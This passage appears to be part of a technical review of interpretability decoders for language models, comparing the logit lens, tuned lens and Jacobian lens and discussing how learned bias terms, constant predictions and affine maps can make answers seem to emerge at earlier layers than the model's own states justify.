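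The six-layer shift is between the first traces of a computation, which are not enough to establish the layer at which "worst" emerges. At layer 3, the tuned lens ranks "worst" last of five words, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". The word is absent from the feed-forward lists for the next five layers and returns in first place at layer 9, where the logit lens ranks it third. A researcher who counted the first appearance in the top five would find a gap of six layers, but one who waited for "worst" to rank first would not find it before layer 9 with either lens.

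Two features of the comparison could inflate the gap. Oskin decodes what each layer adds to the residual stream rather than the running sum, so a word can appear in one layer's update while many other words score higher in the hidden state. The logit lens column also always uses the last position, while the tuned lens column uses an earlier position for some updates, where they seem most relevant to the task. For example, "ever" and "imaginable" are decoded at the word "of". Some of the extra information may therefore come from the choice of position. The comparison also covers only one famous sentence, in one model from a single training run.

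Broader evidence suggests that the tuned lens makes the middle layers more readable. Oskin puts decoding accuracy there at about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens, and treats this as the usual difference between the two methods. About two thirds of the learned lens's readings are still wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show how many layers earlier a typical answer appears.

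A count of the model's 18,432 feed-forward units supports this. The logit lens decodes the output of 38.7% of them into a recognizable category of words. The share rises to 65.3% when either the logit lens or the tuned lens may be used, and in one middle layer it rises from 15% to 73%. Adding a second lens can only raise the figure, so some of the increase might be due to chance, but chance would not obviously produce larger increases in the middle layers, where the logit lens is known to be weak. Neither lens can decode about 35% of the units. Only about 10% are decodable at the last layer, where the translator is close to the identity and can add little.

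### Image patches: little or no gain

The tuned lens does not always make more of a state readable. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) applied it to vision-language models, which convert each patch of an image into a vector and feed these vectors to a language model as if they were words. To test whether a decoder returns words that fit the patch, the researchers gave its top five words for each patch to GPT-5, which judged whether any of them described something in the image or related to it. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases across the paper's three main methods.

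They followed the 2023 recipe closely, starting the translators as the identity and training them on about 1.15 million vectors from 2,000 images. They tested four combinations of a language model and an image encoder, choosing the three on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best. The table gives the percentage of patches with a fitting word, averaged over layers. The last column shows results for their own method, which searches a large store of hidden states from ordinary text for those most similar to the patch's.

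| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens improved on the logit lens in one of the four combinations, by 1.8 points, and did worse in the other three. With OLMo-7B and CLIP it helped in the early layers, but the score fell by 31 to 44 points between layers 24 and 31. LatentLens found fitting words for most patches in all four combinations, so the states did contain meaningful information.

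The training target probably explains much of this. A translator learns to reproduce the model's final prediction at each position, but the prediction at an image patch need not describe that patch. Krojer and colleagues kept the language models frozen and trained only the connection from the image encoder, with a loss that covered the words of the caption, so nothing in the training rewarded a sensible output at the patches themselves. The logit lens already drifts towards next-word prediction there. At a patch showing the printed word "couch", for example, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". A translator that matched the final output better would take the reading further from the patch, so a decline in the late layers is not surprising.

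There was also less drift to correct in image patches than in text. When Krojer and colleagues compared each state with its own starting vector, the similarity for text often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image patches it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. So if the logit lens cannot read patches at layer 2, it is less likely to be because the layers have moved the information into new coordinates.

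### Yes-or-no questions: no clear change

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text, and the tuned lens still made no clear difference. They studied whether different models rely on the same parts of a prompt when answering questions from BoolQ, a dataset of short passages with true-or-false questions. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute the log-odds of "true" against "false". They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, recorded how much the log-odds changed, and correlated these changes between pairs of models.

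With the logit lens, five open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families hardly agreed in the first half of their depth on 500 prompts. The squared correlation stayed below about 0.08 until 55% of the way up, rose sharply between 55% and 70%, and reached 0.40 at the last layer. The logit lens could have caused this late rise if the models already agreed at earlier layers in a form that the output matrix does not read. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with translators trained on other BoolQ questions, using 100 new prompts with 569 deletable sentences. The results did not suggest that the choice of lens had a significant effect.

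Chlenski and colleagues call this check exploratory. It used a single random seed, only some of the layers, and a different amount of training for each model. It also measures where models begin to agree, which may not be where any of them first favours the right answer.

### Why the lens matters more in some cases

The three comparisons differ in model, task and measure, so no single factor can account for the contrast. One difference is that the researcher is looking for the model's final prediction in the case of "worst", but usually for something else in the case of an image patch. Matching the final output more closely therefore helps with "worst" but may hurt with image patches, even if training has gone equally well in both cases.

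The tuned lens's advantage also depends on how much of the logit lens's error the measure detects. When a researcher ranks "worst" against the whole vocabulary, the logit lens can fail because it scores thousands of irrelevant tokens too high, and the tuned lens can correct this. Chlenski and colleagues compared only "true" with "false". They took the difference between the log-odds with and without a sentence, which largely removes a constant preference for either word, and they used a squared correlation, which ignores differences in scale. The translator can therefore help mainly by correcting the direction that separates "true" from "false" in the state.

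If that direction had drifted far, the tuned lens should have moved the rise in agreement to an earlier layer. It did not, which is weak evidence that the models form the relevant contrast late. The logit lens's full distribution came within 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) of the final one only in the last one to three layers of each model, so the match over the whole vocabulary could have improved substantially in earlier layers. A large improvement in the overall match can evidently leave the depth profile of one contrast almost unchanged.

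## Prior knowledge that a trained lens adds to the reading

A tuned lens can add information to its early readings that is not in the hidden state. For example, its translator can learn from the model's outputs that "the" is a common word and add this to every reading, even if the model's state at layer 3 on a particular prompt does not contain it. Descriptions of the tuned lens often assume instead that its early readings come from the hidden state alone. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, on the technical notes site Oliver's Notes, states that an affine map "cannot manufacture a prediction that the layer does not contain". *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) similarly holds that a lens trained on the model's output cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed, and cites Belrose and colleagues for this. Belrose and colleagues made a weaker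 claim, that the training target gives a lens no incentive to learn more than the model has learned, which includes a great deal that is not in its state at an early layer on a particular prompt.

*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from tuned-lens readings that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. That conclusion is justified only if the early readings depend little on what the translator learned in training.

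### What the data-processing inequality rules out

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory about what can happen to information as it passes through successive steps. Let X be the prompt, H the hidden state at some layer and position, and Q the distribution that the lens returns. Once training is over, the lens is a fixed function of H, so the prompt can affect Q only through H:

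X → H → Q, and therefore I(X; Q) ≤ I(X; H)

I(X; H) is the mutual information between the prompt and the state, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality means that the reading cannot carry more information about the prompt than the state does. If two prompts produce identical states, a fixed lens returns the same reading for both. This happens at layer 0, where the state depends only on the current token and, in some models, its position. If a question about France and one about Italy both end in "is" at the same position, no lens can distinguish them at that layer.

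This guarantee does not depend on the map being affine. It would hold for any fixed decoder, including a large neural network.

The inequality limits how much readings can differ between prompts, but not what they have in common. A lens that returns "Paris" for every prompt satisfies the inequality at any layer, because its output carries no information about the prompt, yet it is correct whenever the answer is Paris.

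Training favours a lens of this kind when the state is uninformative. Suppose the lens has to return a single distribution q for all prompts, and let pᵢ be the model's final distribution on prompt i. The training loss is the average divergence from pᵢ to q, which is smallest when

q(v) = average of pᵢ(v) over all prompts i

for every token v. This is the constant-prediction baseline, the best prediction available to a decoder that ignores the hidden state.

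### An answer at layer 0

At layer 0 of the two-token model, where both states are (0, 0), the tuned lens's scores are simply the two numbers in its bias term. The model's average probability for Paris is

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

and the best bias term reproduces it with a logit difference of about 0.99, for example (0.99, 0). The lens then gives Paris a probability of 0.73 on every prompt.

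Under the top-1 criterion, the answer to every France prompt therefore first appears at layer 0, before attention has brought in any information about the country. On Italy prompts, Rome first appears at layer 1. This difference comes only from the proportions of the training data, though a researcher could mistake it for evidence that France prompts are easier for the model than Italy prompts.

The tuned lens also scores better on the usual measures. At layer 0, the logit lens gives each city 0.50, which diverges from the final output by 0.47 bits on average, and the bias term reduces this to 0.32 bits. A lower loss than the logit lens at an early layer therefore does not prove that the tuned lens has found anything in the state. Low bias in Belrose and colleagues' sense does not prove it either, because they compare average probabilities, and the best constant matches the model's averages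 exactly. Their causal tests cannot detect the problem because they change part of the state and record the effect, and a constant does not change with the state.

Averaging can even make a lens more accurate than the model it is trained to imitate. *Belief State Geometry* gave Gemma 4 models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-symbol probabilities are known. At early to middle layers, the tuned lens came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did. The paper argues that because the lens was not trained on the true probabilities, the model must hold a near-optimal prediction that later layers make worse. That may be correct, and the paper has other evidence from probes, but averaging could also produce this result. Suppose the true probability is 0.80 and the model outputs 0.95 on one prompt and 0.65 on another. A lens that cannot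 distinguish the two prompts learns to return the average, 0.80, which matches the true probability even though no state contains that prediction.

### The bias term in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found evidence of such constants in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, and one of its lens comparisons examines how the tuned lens differs from the logit lens in that model.

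Each lens associates every vocabulary token with a direction in the hidden state, and the token's score rises as the state moves in that direction. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for each token and averaged it over the vocabulary. They also compared the lenses' output distributions on held-out text. In the first third of the model's layers, the average similarity was about 0.9, yet the lenses almost never agreed on the top token. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's bias term, the divergence between the two distributions fell to nearly zero.

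They conclude that the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity in these layers, that its advantage in predicting the output comes from the bias term alone, and that the lens is therefore "ignoring the input".

The last step does not quite follow. With the identity as its matrix, the lens computes

zℓ(v) = w(v) · N(h(ℓ, t) + bℓ)

Apart from the rescaling in N, this is the logit lens's score plus a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. The state still affects the reading, and a fixed penalty can even make it easier to read. Suppose the logit lens gives these scores:

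| Prompt | "Supporters" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Italy | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The logit lens returns "Supporters" on both prompts. If the bias term takes 4 points from "Supporters", the lens returns the right capital on each, although the improvement comes entirely from a constant. If the bias term also adds 2 points to "Paris", the lens returns "Paris" on both. Removing the bias term would restore the logit lens's readings exactly in either case, so to tell the cases apart, a researcher has to check how much the readings vary between prompts with the bias term in place. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful readings from any of the three lenses in this part of the model, so the bias term probably reveals little there.

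Training may also keep the translator's matrix close to the identity. The matrix starts as the identity, and weight decay can pull it back. Krojer and colleagues note this effect for their translators, which they wrote as the identity plus a learned correction. If Gurnee and colleagues trained their lens in a similar way, the early states may hold some information that a less restricted map could use.

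A large bias term may still reflect the model's own computation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, notes that bias terms may bridge differences in coordinates between layers or encode learned priors about the task. The tuned lens's bias term can do both, since it stands in for the average of the updates still to come. If later layers usually raise the score of "the", the bias term will raise it too. The preference for "the" then comes from the model, but from its later layers rather than the state the researcher is reading.

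The logit lens also adds constants, even though it involves no training. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* examines a constant that GPT-2's output step adds to the scores. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, the constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing it lowered the correct answer's rank under the logit lens at layer 0 from 43 to 910. This is an informal result for one model, but it suggests that word frequency can produce a fairly high rank at an early layer under either lens.

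### Frequent tokens in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues interpret frequent tokens in early readings as the model's own statistical guesses. They sorted each model's vocabulary by how often tokens occur in English Wikipedia and divided it into four buckets:

| Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

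They then cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, gave the beginnings to four models, and recorded which bucket the tuned lens's top token came from at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than three quarters of the top tokens at layer 1 but only 33% of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent made up about 10% of the early readings, and almost all of those readings had changed by the final layer.

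Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers have little context to work with, so their best strategy is to guess words that are common in the corpus. But this reasoning applies equally well to the lens. Its translator is trained to match the model's final output using the information in the state, and when the state contains little, the best reading is close to the model's average output.

With the logit lens, by contrast, most of the top tokens in the early layers are outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure to decode early states. They add that tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000, so that bucket would collect most of the noise. Their explanation is reasonable, but we would also expect this result if the tuned lens's frequent tokens came from its bias term, which the logit lens lacks.

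The researchers give several reasons to reject the possibility that the lens itself introduces the frequent tokens. For each reason, we can ask whether a lens that ignored the hidden state would produce the same result.

They computed the average probability of every token at each layer under both lenses and compared it with the average at the final layer. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens greatly underestimated frequent tokens in the early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens does not give frequent tokens extra probability. However, a lens that gives the same output for every input would also pass this test perfectly, because the best constant output is the final average. In the two-token model, the average probability of Paris is 0.73 both in the layer 0 reading and in the final output.

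The test also can't show how often a token ranks first, because it compares only average probabilities. A token can rank first on every prompt with an average probability of only 5%, provided that no other token has more. Frequent tokens can therefore rank first much more often in early readings than in final ones, even when their average probabilities match.

Gupta and colleagues argue that because the translators for all layers are trained with the same loss, a preference caused by the lens should appear at every layer, whereas frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. This argument rules out a loss that promotes frequent tokens whatever the state contains, but not a translator that relies on its bias term only where the state is uninformative. This happens in the two-token model, where the bias term determines the reading at layer 0 and the state determines it at layer 1.

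The token "the" accounts for 4–5% of the corpus. The researchers cut its contribution to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and trained new translators, so that it influenced training about as much as a token from the third bucket. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, far ahead of tokens from the third bucket.

This is the strongest of their arguments, because some constant lenses would fail the test. If the loss gives each token a weight c(v), the best constant becomes

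q(v) ∝ c(v) × average of pᵢ(v)

With an average probability of 5% and a weight of 0.001, "the" would have a probability of about 0.005% and would almost never rank first. It still ranked first often, which suggests that training on "the" itself is not the cause.

A constant bias term could still raise the probability of "the" indirectly. The translator's output passes through the model's fixed unembedding matrix, so a bias that raises "of", "and" and "a" will also raise "the" if the rows for frequent tokens share a direction. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) makes this plausible. It argues that language models encode a unigram prior, the frequency of each token regardless of context, and associates it with a direction in the final state. The result also depends on how the researchers reduced the contribution of "the". If they reduced the weight of positions where "the" comes next, rather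 than its term in the loss at every position, training on the remaining positions would still lead the lens to treat "the" as fairly probable.

The experiment changes how the loss treats one token but does not vary the hidden state, so it cannot show that "the" comes from the state. The paper's activation-patching experiment does not rely on the lens, but it concerns answers to multiple-choice and sentiment questions. A more direct test would apply the same translators with the hidden states removed or exchanged. This would take little work, because Gupta and colleagues used publicly available translators for their main results. Until that test is run, the frequent tokens are weak evidence about what Pythia or Llama computes in its first layers. Gurnee and colleagues' result makes the bias term a likely source of these tokens, but it comes from a different model and a separately trained lens.

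### What early states do contain

According to Gupta and colleagues' figures, almost a quarter of the top tokens at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B fall outside the ten most frequent tokens. A lens that ignored the hidden state would return the same token every time, so the state must account for this variation, although not necessarily for correct predictions.

Early states always contain the current token, and sometimes that is enough to predict the next one. In the twelve-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, "Abraham" yields "Lincoln" after a single layer. The paper also reports how often each lens's top token was the actual next token in the text:

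| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After the first layer | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After the sixth layer | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After the last layer | 39.0% | 39.0% |

If "the" is about as common in this text as in Gupta and colleagues' corpus, a lens that always returned "the" would score 4–5%. The tuned lens scores 3.5% on the starting vectors, which is five times the logit lens's score but no better than always returning "the". A first-crossing rule would still assign an emergence layer of 0 to every token the tuned lens gets right there. After the first layer, the tuned lens scores 9.0%, about twice what always returning "the" would score, so the state must be contributing by then.

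A second useful baseline is what the current token alone can predict. *Future Lens* (2023) trains decoders to predict several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state, and compares its results with a bigram baseline, which predicts the next token from the current one. A reading that beats the constant but not the bigram baseline does draw on the hidden state, but it gives no evidence that the model has used the rest of the prompt. This distinction matters a great deal for "The capital of France is", because the current token is "is", but hardly at all for "Abraham".

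### Controls for constant predictions

The simplest control is to compare every reading with a constant one, but there are several ways to choose the constant. Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias term. Keeping the bias term and removing the state instead can miss part of the constant, because hidden states have a non-zero average and the matrix transforms that average too. At layer 1 of the two-token model, the bias term is zero and alone gives Paris a probability of 0.50, while the average state gives it 0.77. The best constant gives it 0.73.

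The best constant is the fairest comparison, because it is the most that a lens could achieve without the state. For a lens trained to match the model, it is the model's average output on the evaluation text. For predictions of the actual next token, researchers can use token frequencies, which *The Direction of Ignorance* estimates by counting tokens in the Pile, a large text collection:

p(v) = count of v / total count of all tokens

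The useful quantity is then the reading's improvement over the constant. On a France prompt, the tuned lens gives Paris 0.73 at layer 0, an improvement of zero. At layer 1 it gives 0.88, an improvement of log₂(0.88 / 0.73), or 0.27 bits. On an Italy prompt, Rome improves by 1.7 bits at the same layer, because the constant gave it only 0.27. (V-information builds on improvements of this kind.)

Shuffling tests directly whether a reading depends on the prompt. The researcher gives the lens a state from the same layer of another, randomly chosen prompt and compares its reading with the original prompt's answer. In the two-token model, the tuned lens would agree with the model's top choice this often:

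| Layer | Own state | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 68% |

Shuffling does not change the score at layer 0, so the 80% there does not depend on the state. At layer 1, shuffling lowers the score sharply, to below the constant's 80%, because the lens now returns Rome on some France prompts. A lens that beats its shuffled score may therefore still be no better than the best constant.

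Researchers can also shuffle states only between positions with the same current token. This preserves whatever that token predicts by itself, so any drop in accuracy must come from losing information about the wider context.

Another version shuffles the training data to measure what a decoder can learn when states and labels are unrelated. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with probes on three artificial tasks, exchanging whole sequences of labels between inputs so that a control probe could still learn which labels are common at each position. The control probes' accuracy stayed at the level that position alone allows, about 50%, 24% and 18% on the three tasks, and did not vary from layer to layer. The real probes reached 94% to 100%. Training a tuned lens on shuffled pairs would similarly show how much of a normally trained lens's early accuracy requires no information from the state.

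All these comparisons need prompts that the decoder has not seen in training. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes. In 72% of the cases where a probe learned something, the paper classifies the result as memorization because the learning did not carry over to test examples. An affine translator trained on millions of tokens is less likely to memorize, but training one on a small set of questions raises the risk.

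Balanced answers are the best protection against mistaking a constant preference for a particular word for recognition. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used them to test readings of image patches in a vision-language model. It took the share of dog patches on which "dog" scored higher than "cat" and subtracted the share of cat patches on which "dog" scored higher. A constant preference for "dog" raises both shares equally and cancels out. Under the logit lens, "dog" beat "cat" even on cat patches until about layer 45, and the difference between the two shares was small and unstable until about layer 50. Testing only dog patches would have made the early layers appear to recognize dogs. The test used only one pair of words and twelve images, but any pair of answers would allow the same calculation.

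In the two-token model, Paris ranks first on all France prompts and all Italy prompts at layer 0, so the difference between the two shares is zero. At layer 1, the difference is 100 percentage points under the tuned lens and −100 under the logit lens. Researchers can apply the same comparison to the emergence layer by pairing prompts and taking the first layer at which the lens gets both answers right, which is layer 1 under the tuned lens and layer 2 under the logit lens. The data-processing inequality rules out any layer at which the two states are identical.

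Studies that relate emergence layers to data from outside the model can add controls for the layers themselves. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) improves predictions of how long people take to read a word by including the depth at which a model resolves it. The improvement disappeared when the layer order was shuffled. It also disappeared in four networks with untrained weights, so tokenization and architecture alone could not explain it. These controls test whether depth carries information on average, but would not reveal that a particular answer came from a bias term.

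A reading can pass the constant, shuffling and balanced-answer tests and still show the answer at too early a layer. A translator that has learned which capital belongs to which country could pass all three tests on states that contain only the country.

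## Translation or computation: the tuned lens compared with the Jacobian lens

A tuned lens can return "Paris" at a layer because the state already holds the answer in a format that the output matrix cannot read, and the translator converts it. It can also return "Paris" when the state holds only the country and the translator computes the capital. The emergence layer describes the model in the first case, but in the second it only shows how early an outside procedure could have predicted the model's output.

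### One matrix, two descriptions

At layer 1 of the two-token model, the tuned lens's matrix swaps the two numbers in the state, which turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) on a France prompt. We can describe this as translation, in which case layer 1 has already retrieved Paris and written it as (0, 2), and the matrix rewrites it in the output format. We can equally describe it as computation, in which case (0, 2) stands for France and the matrix looks up the capital. The model retrieves Paris by layer 1 under the first description, but not until layer 2 under the second.

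The readings cannot distinguish between these descriptions, because the states, the matrix and the probabilities are the same in both. More prompts of the same kind would not help. This model answers only one question about each country, so any state that identifies the country also identifies its capital.

If a larger model also produced (0, 2) at the end of "The currency of France is", that would be some evidence that the state stands for the country, but the state could still hold Paris already, because models can retrieve facts before they need them. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its paper on the Jacobian lens. Given "Michael Jordan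 plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts about Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago", at the word "Jordan", before it reaches the word "sport". Transplanting the state into another prompt could do more to separate the descriptions, because it tests how the model uses the state.

### Relations that an affine map can perform

A tuned lens translator is an affine map, and an affine map is enough to look up some facts, so the translator could be computing an answer itself. Hernandez and colleagues showed that such a map is enough for some relations in their work on linear relation decoding. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they used gradients to derive one linear map for each relation, which takes the representation of a subject to the representation of the object. The map for "plays instrument", for example, produces "trumpet"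 from "Miles Davis".

A matrix can also store facts that follow no pattern at all. If the directions c₁, …, cₙ for n countries are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, then some matrix A satisfies

A cᵢ = pᵢ for every country i

whatever the directions pᵢ for the capitals are. A state in the 48-layer GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers, which leaves room for every country in the world. Training on ordinary text would teach a translator only those capitals that come up often enough to affect the loss, but the affine form does not rule any of them out.

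The same matrix also has to serve prompts about languages and currencies, and it can do this by adding scores. Suppose a state has one component for France and another for the fact that the prompt asks for a capital, and that the translator turns them into these scores:

| Token | From "France" | From "a capital is wanted" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

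Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Nanda suggests, a model might work out in parallel that the answer has to do with France and that it is a capital, then add the two. The sum would rank "Paris" first, although neither component alone distinguishes it from every other token. He thinks this is unlikely for the Anthropic results because of the swap experiments discussed below. Where it does happen, there is little difference between translating the state and computing the answer from it, since the state already contains everything the sum requires. Whether "Paris" is "in" the state is then partly a matter of definition.

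### What matching the model's output protects against

Belrose and colleagues defend the tuned lens by arguing that training it to match the model's output does not reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This argument works well for facts the model does not know.

An emergence layer is a claim about the layers up to ℓ, so it doesn't cover computation that the model has yet to do. "What the model has learned" is broader, because it includes the weights of every layer. Suppose that (0, 2) stands for France in the two-token model, and that only layer 2 stores the capital. At layer 1, a translator that leaves the state unchanged has a loss of 2.2 bits, the best constant prediction has an average loss of 0.32 bits, and a translator that looks up the capital has a loss of zero. Training therefore rewards the translator for doing layer 2's computation. More generally,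 the target is the result of all the remaining computation, so the best translator does as much of that computation as an affine map can.

The affine form is then the main safeguard against the tuned lens doing the model's computation itself, since an affine map cannot reproduce most of what twenty layers of attention and feed-forward networks do. Belrose and colleagues also connect the tuned lens with model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. An affine map between the two halves is enough to make independently trained networks work together with little loss of performance, which suggests that such maps mostly translate. But a stitched network still has its upper layers to finish the computation. The tuned lens passes the mapped state directly to the output matrix, so only the map can do any computation that remains.

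### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained translator with an average of the model's own gradients. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case, the entry in row i and column j records how much the i-th number of a late state changes for each small unit of change in the j-th number of the state being read. Gurnee and colleagues compute this matrix for many positions and prompts and take the average:

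J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The lens then multiplies the state by this matrix and applies the usual normalization and unembedding matrix:

zℓ(v) = w(v) · N(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t))

Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity gives the logit lens. The later positions t′ matter because a state can influence words the model outputs well after the next one. A high score for a word means that, on average across contexts, the state tends to make the model output that word now or later.

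Gurnee and colleagues computed the Jacobian lens by averaging over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they took the gradients of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings. This takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the target state. Ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two lenses on their measures.

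A gradient from a single prompt would mix the state's general effect on what the model says with its effect in that particular prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general effect. Suppose a change in the direction for "France" raises the score of "France" in 20% of contexts, and the score of "Paris" only in the 1% that ask for a capital. If the effects are the same size, "France" gets twenty times the weight of "Paris" in the average, and the lens decodes the state as "France". Hernandez and colleagues also used gradients, but they derived a separate map for each relation, which is why theirs can map a musician to an instrument.

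The Jacobian lens has no bias term, the component that gave the tuned lens its early predictions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At layer 0 of the two-token model, the state is (0, 0), and multiplying it by any matrix still gives (0, 0). The Jacobian lens therefore assigns each city a probability of 0.50, while the tuned lens assigns Paris 0.73 on every prompt. In a real model the average state is rarely zero, so the Jacobian lens can still show a constant preference for some tokens.

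### The same states with a different layer 2

The two-token model's table lists which states layer 2 receives and which it produces, but leaves open what layer 2 would do with other states. This makes no difference to the tuned lens and a great deal of difference to the Jacobian lens. Consider two possible versions of the layer:

- A swapping layer exchanges the two numbers of any state.
- A threshold layer adds (2, −2) if the second number is larger and (−2, 2) if the first is larger.

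Both turn (0, 2) into (2, 0) and (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the model behaves identically on every prompt. Their gradients differ. With the swapping layer, a small increase in the second number of the state becomes a small increase in the first number of the output, and the Jacobian is the swap matrix. With the threshold layer, a small change does not affect which vector the layer adds. The change passes through untouched, and the Jacobian is the identity. On a France prompt at layer 1, the readings are:

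| Layer 2 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Rome 0.88 | Paris 0.88 | Paris 0.88 |
| Threshold | Rome 0.88 | Paris 0.88 | Rome 0.88 |

The threshold version illustrates Nanda's explanation of why gradients should work better than a fitted map. A fitted map gives the best prediction of the final state from the current one, which includes whatever later layers usually compute. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to alter what the nonlinear parts of the network do, so the model "just reports the contents of the activations".

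The example also shows two limits of the argument. With the threshold layer, the Jacobian lens does not perform the lookup, but it returns "Rome", which is no better than the logit lens. With the swapping layer, it returns "Paris" even if the swap is how the model looks up capitals. A gradient leaves out later computation only where that computation is nonlinear, so if later layers look up a fact with a linear map in most contexts, the Jacobian lens will include the lookup.

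### When an average gradient equals a fitted slope

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out how an average gradient relates to a fit. Let y = f(h) be the late state that the remaining layers produce from h. The least-squares fit, which minimizes the average squared error, has the slope

W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the states and Cov(y, h) records how y varies with h. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a result known as Stein's lemma gives

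average of ∂f/∂h = W

When the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average gradient and the fitted slope are the same matrix. Otherwise, the difference between them depends on how the inputs' departure from normality covaries with the output.

We can check this on the threshold layer by following a single number, x, the first entry of the state minus the second. On a France prompt x goes from −2 to 2, and on an Italy prompt from 2 to −2, so the best line through these two points has a slope of −1. The gradient at both points is +1. Now suppose that x instead follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Some states then fall right at the threshold, where a tiny change in x lowers the output by 8. Including them brings the average gradient down to

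1 − 8 × 0.20 ≈ −0.60

where 0.20 is the height of the curve at zero. The least-squares slope is also −0.60.

If the states were Gaussian, the average gradient would contain exactly as much of the later computation as a least-squares fit to the same target, which complicates the view that a gradient is causal and a fit merely correlational. The contrast between the methods must therefore come from non-Gaussian states or from other differences between the lenses. In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out that activity along the Jacobian lens's directions is "spiky", mostly small with occasional large values, which is some reason to think the states are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues measured the errors due to nonlinearity and to non-Gaussian states in Qwen3-8B and found that both were smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that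 this explains why the lens fails in early layers.

The theorem does not cover the tuned lens itself, which minimizes a divergence between output distributions instead of a squared error. The tuned lens also targets the prediction for the current position, while the Jacobian lens averages over that position and all later ones. Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions, because variants restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens, though Gurnee and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent across variants. Fitting a least-squares map to the same average of later states would show how much of the difference is due to gradients.

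The Jacobian lens needs no training, but computing it still involves choices. Yan and colleagues found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the total gradient strength. Averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest gradients made the lens significantly better at returning correct intermediate concepts. An emergence layer under the Jacobian lens could therefore also depend on the averaging method.

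### "Red" at layer 38

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading 25 evenly spaced layers numbered from 0 to 100. One of their examples is a multi-hop prompt whose answer is "red". To get there, the model has to identify Mars, which the prompt doesn't name.

The tuned lens returns "red" from layer 38 onwards. The first coherent readings from the Jacobian lens are "color", followed in later layers by "Mars" and then "red". The logit lens also returns "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". "Red" therefore first appears at a much earlier layer with the tuned lens than with the Jacobian lens, and only the Jacobian lens gives a sequence that looks like steps of reasoning.

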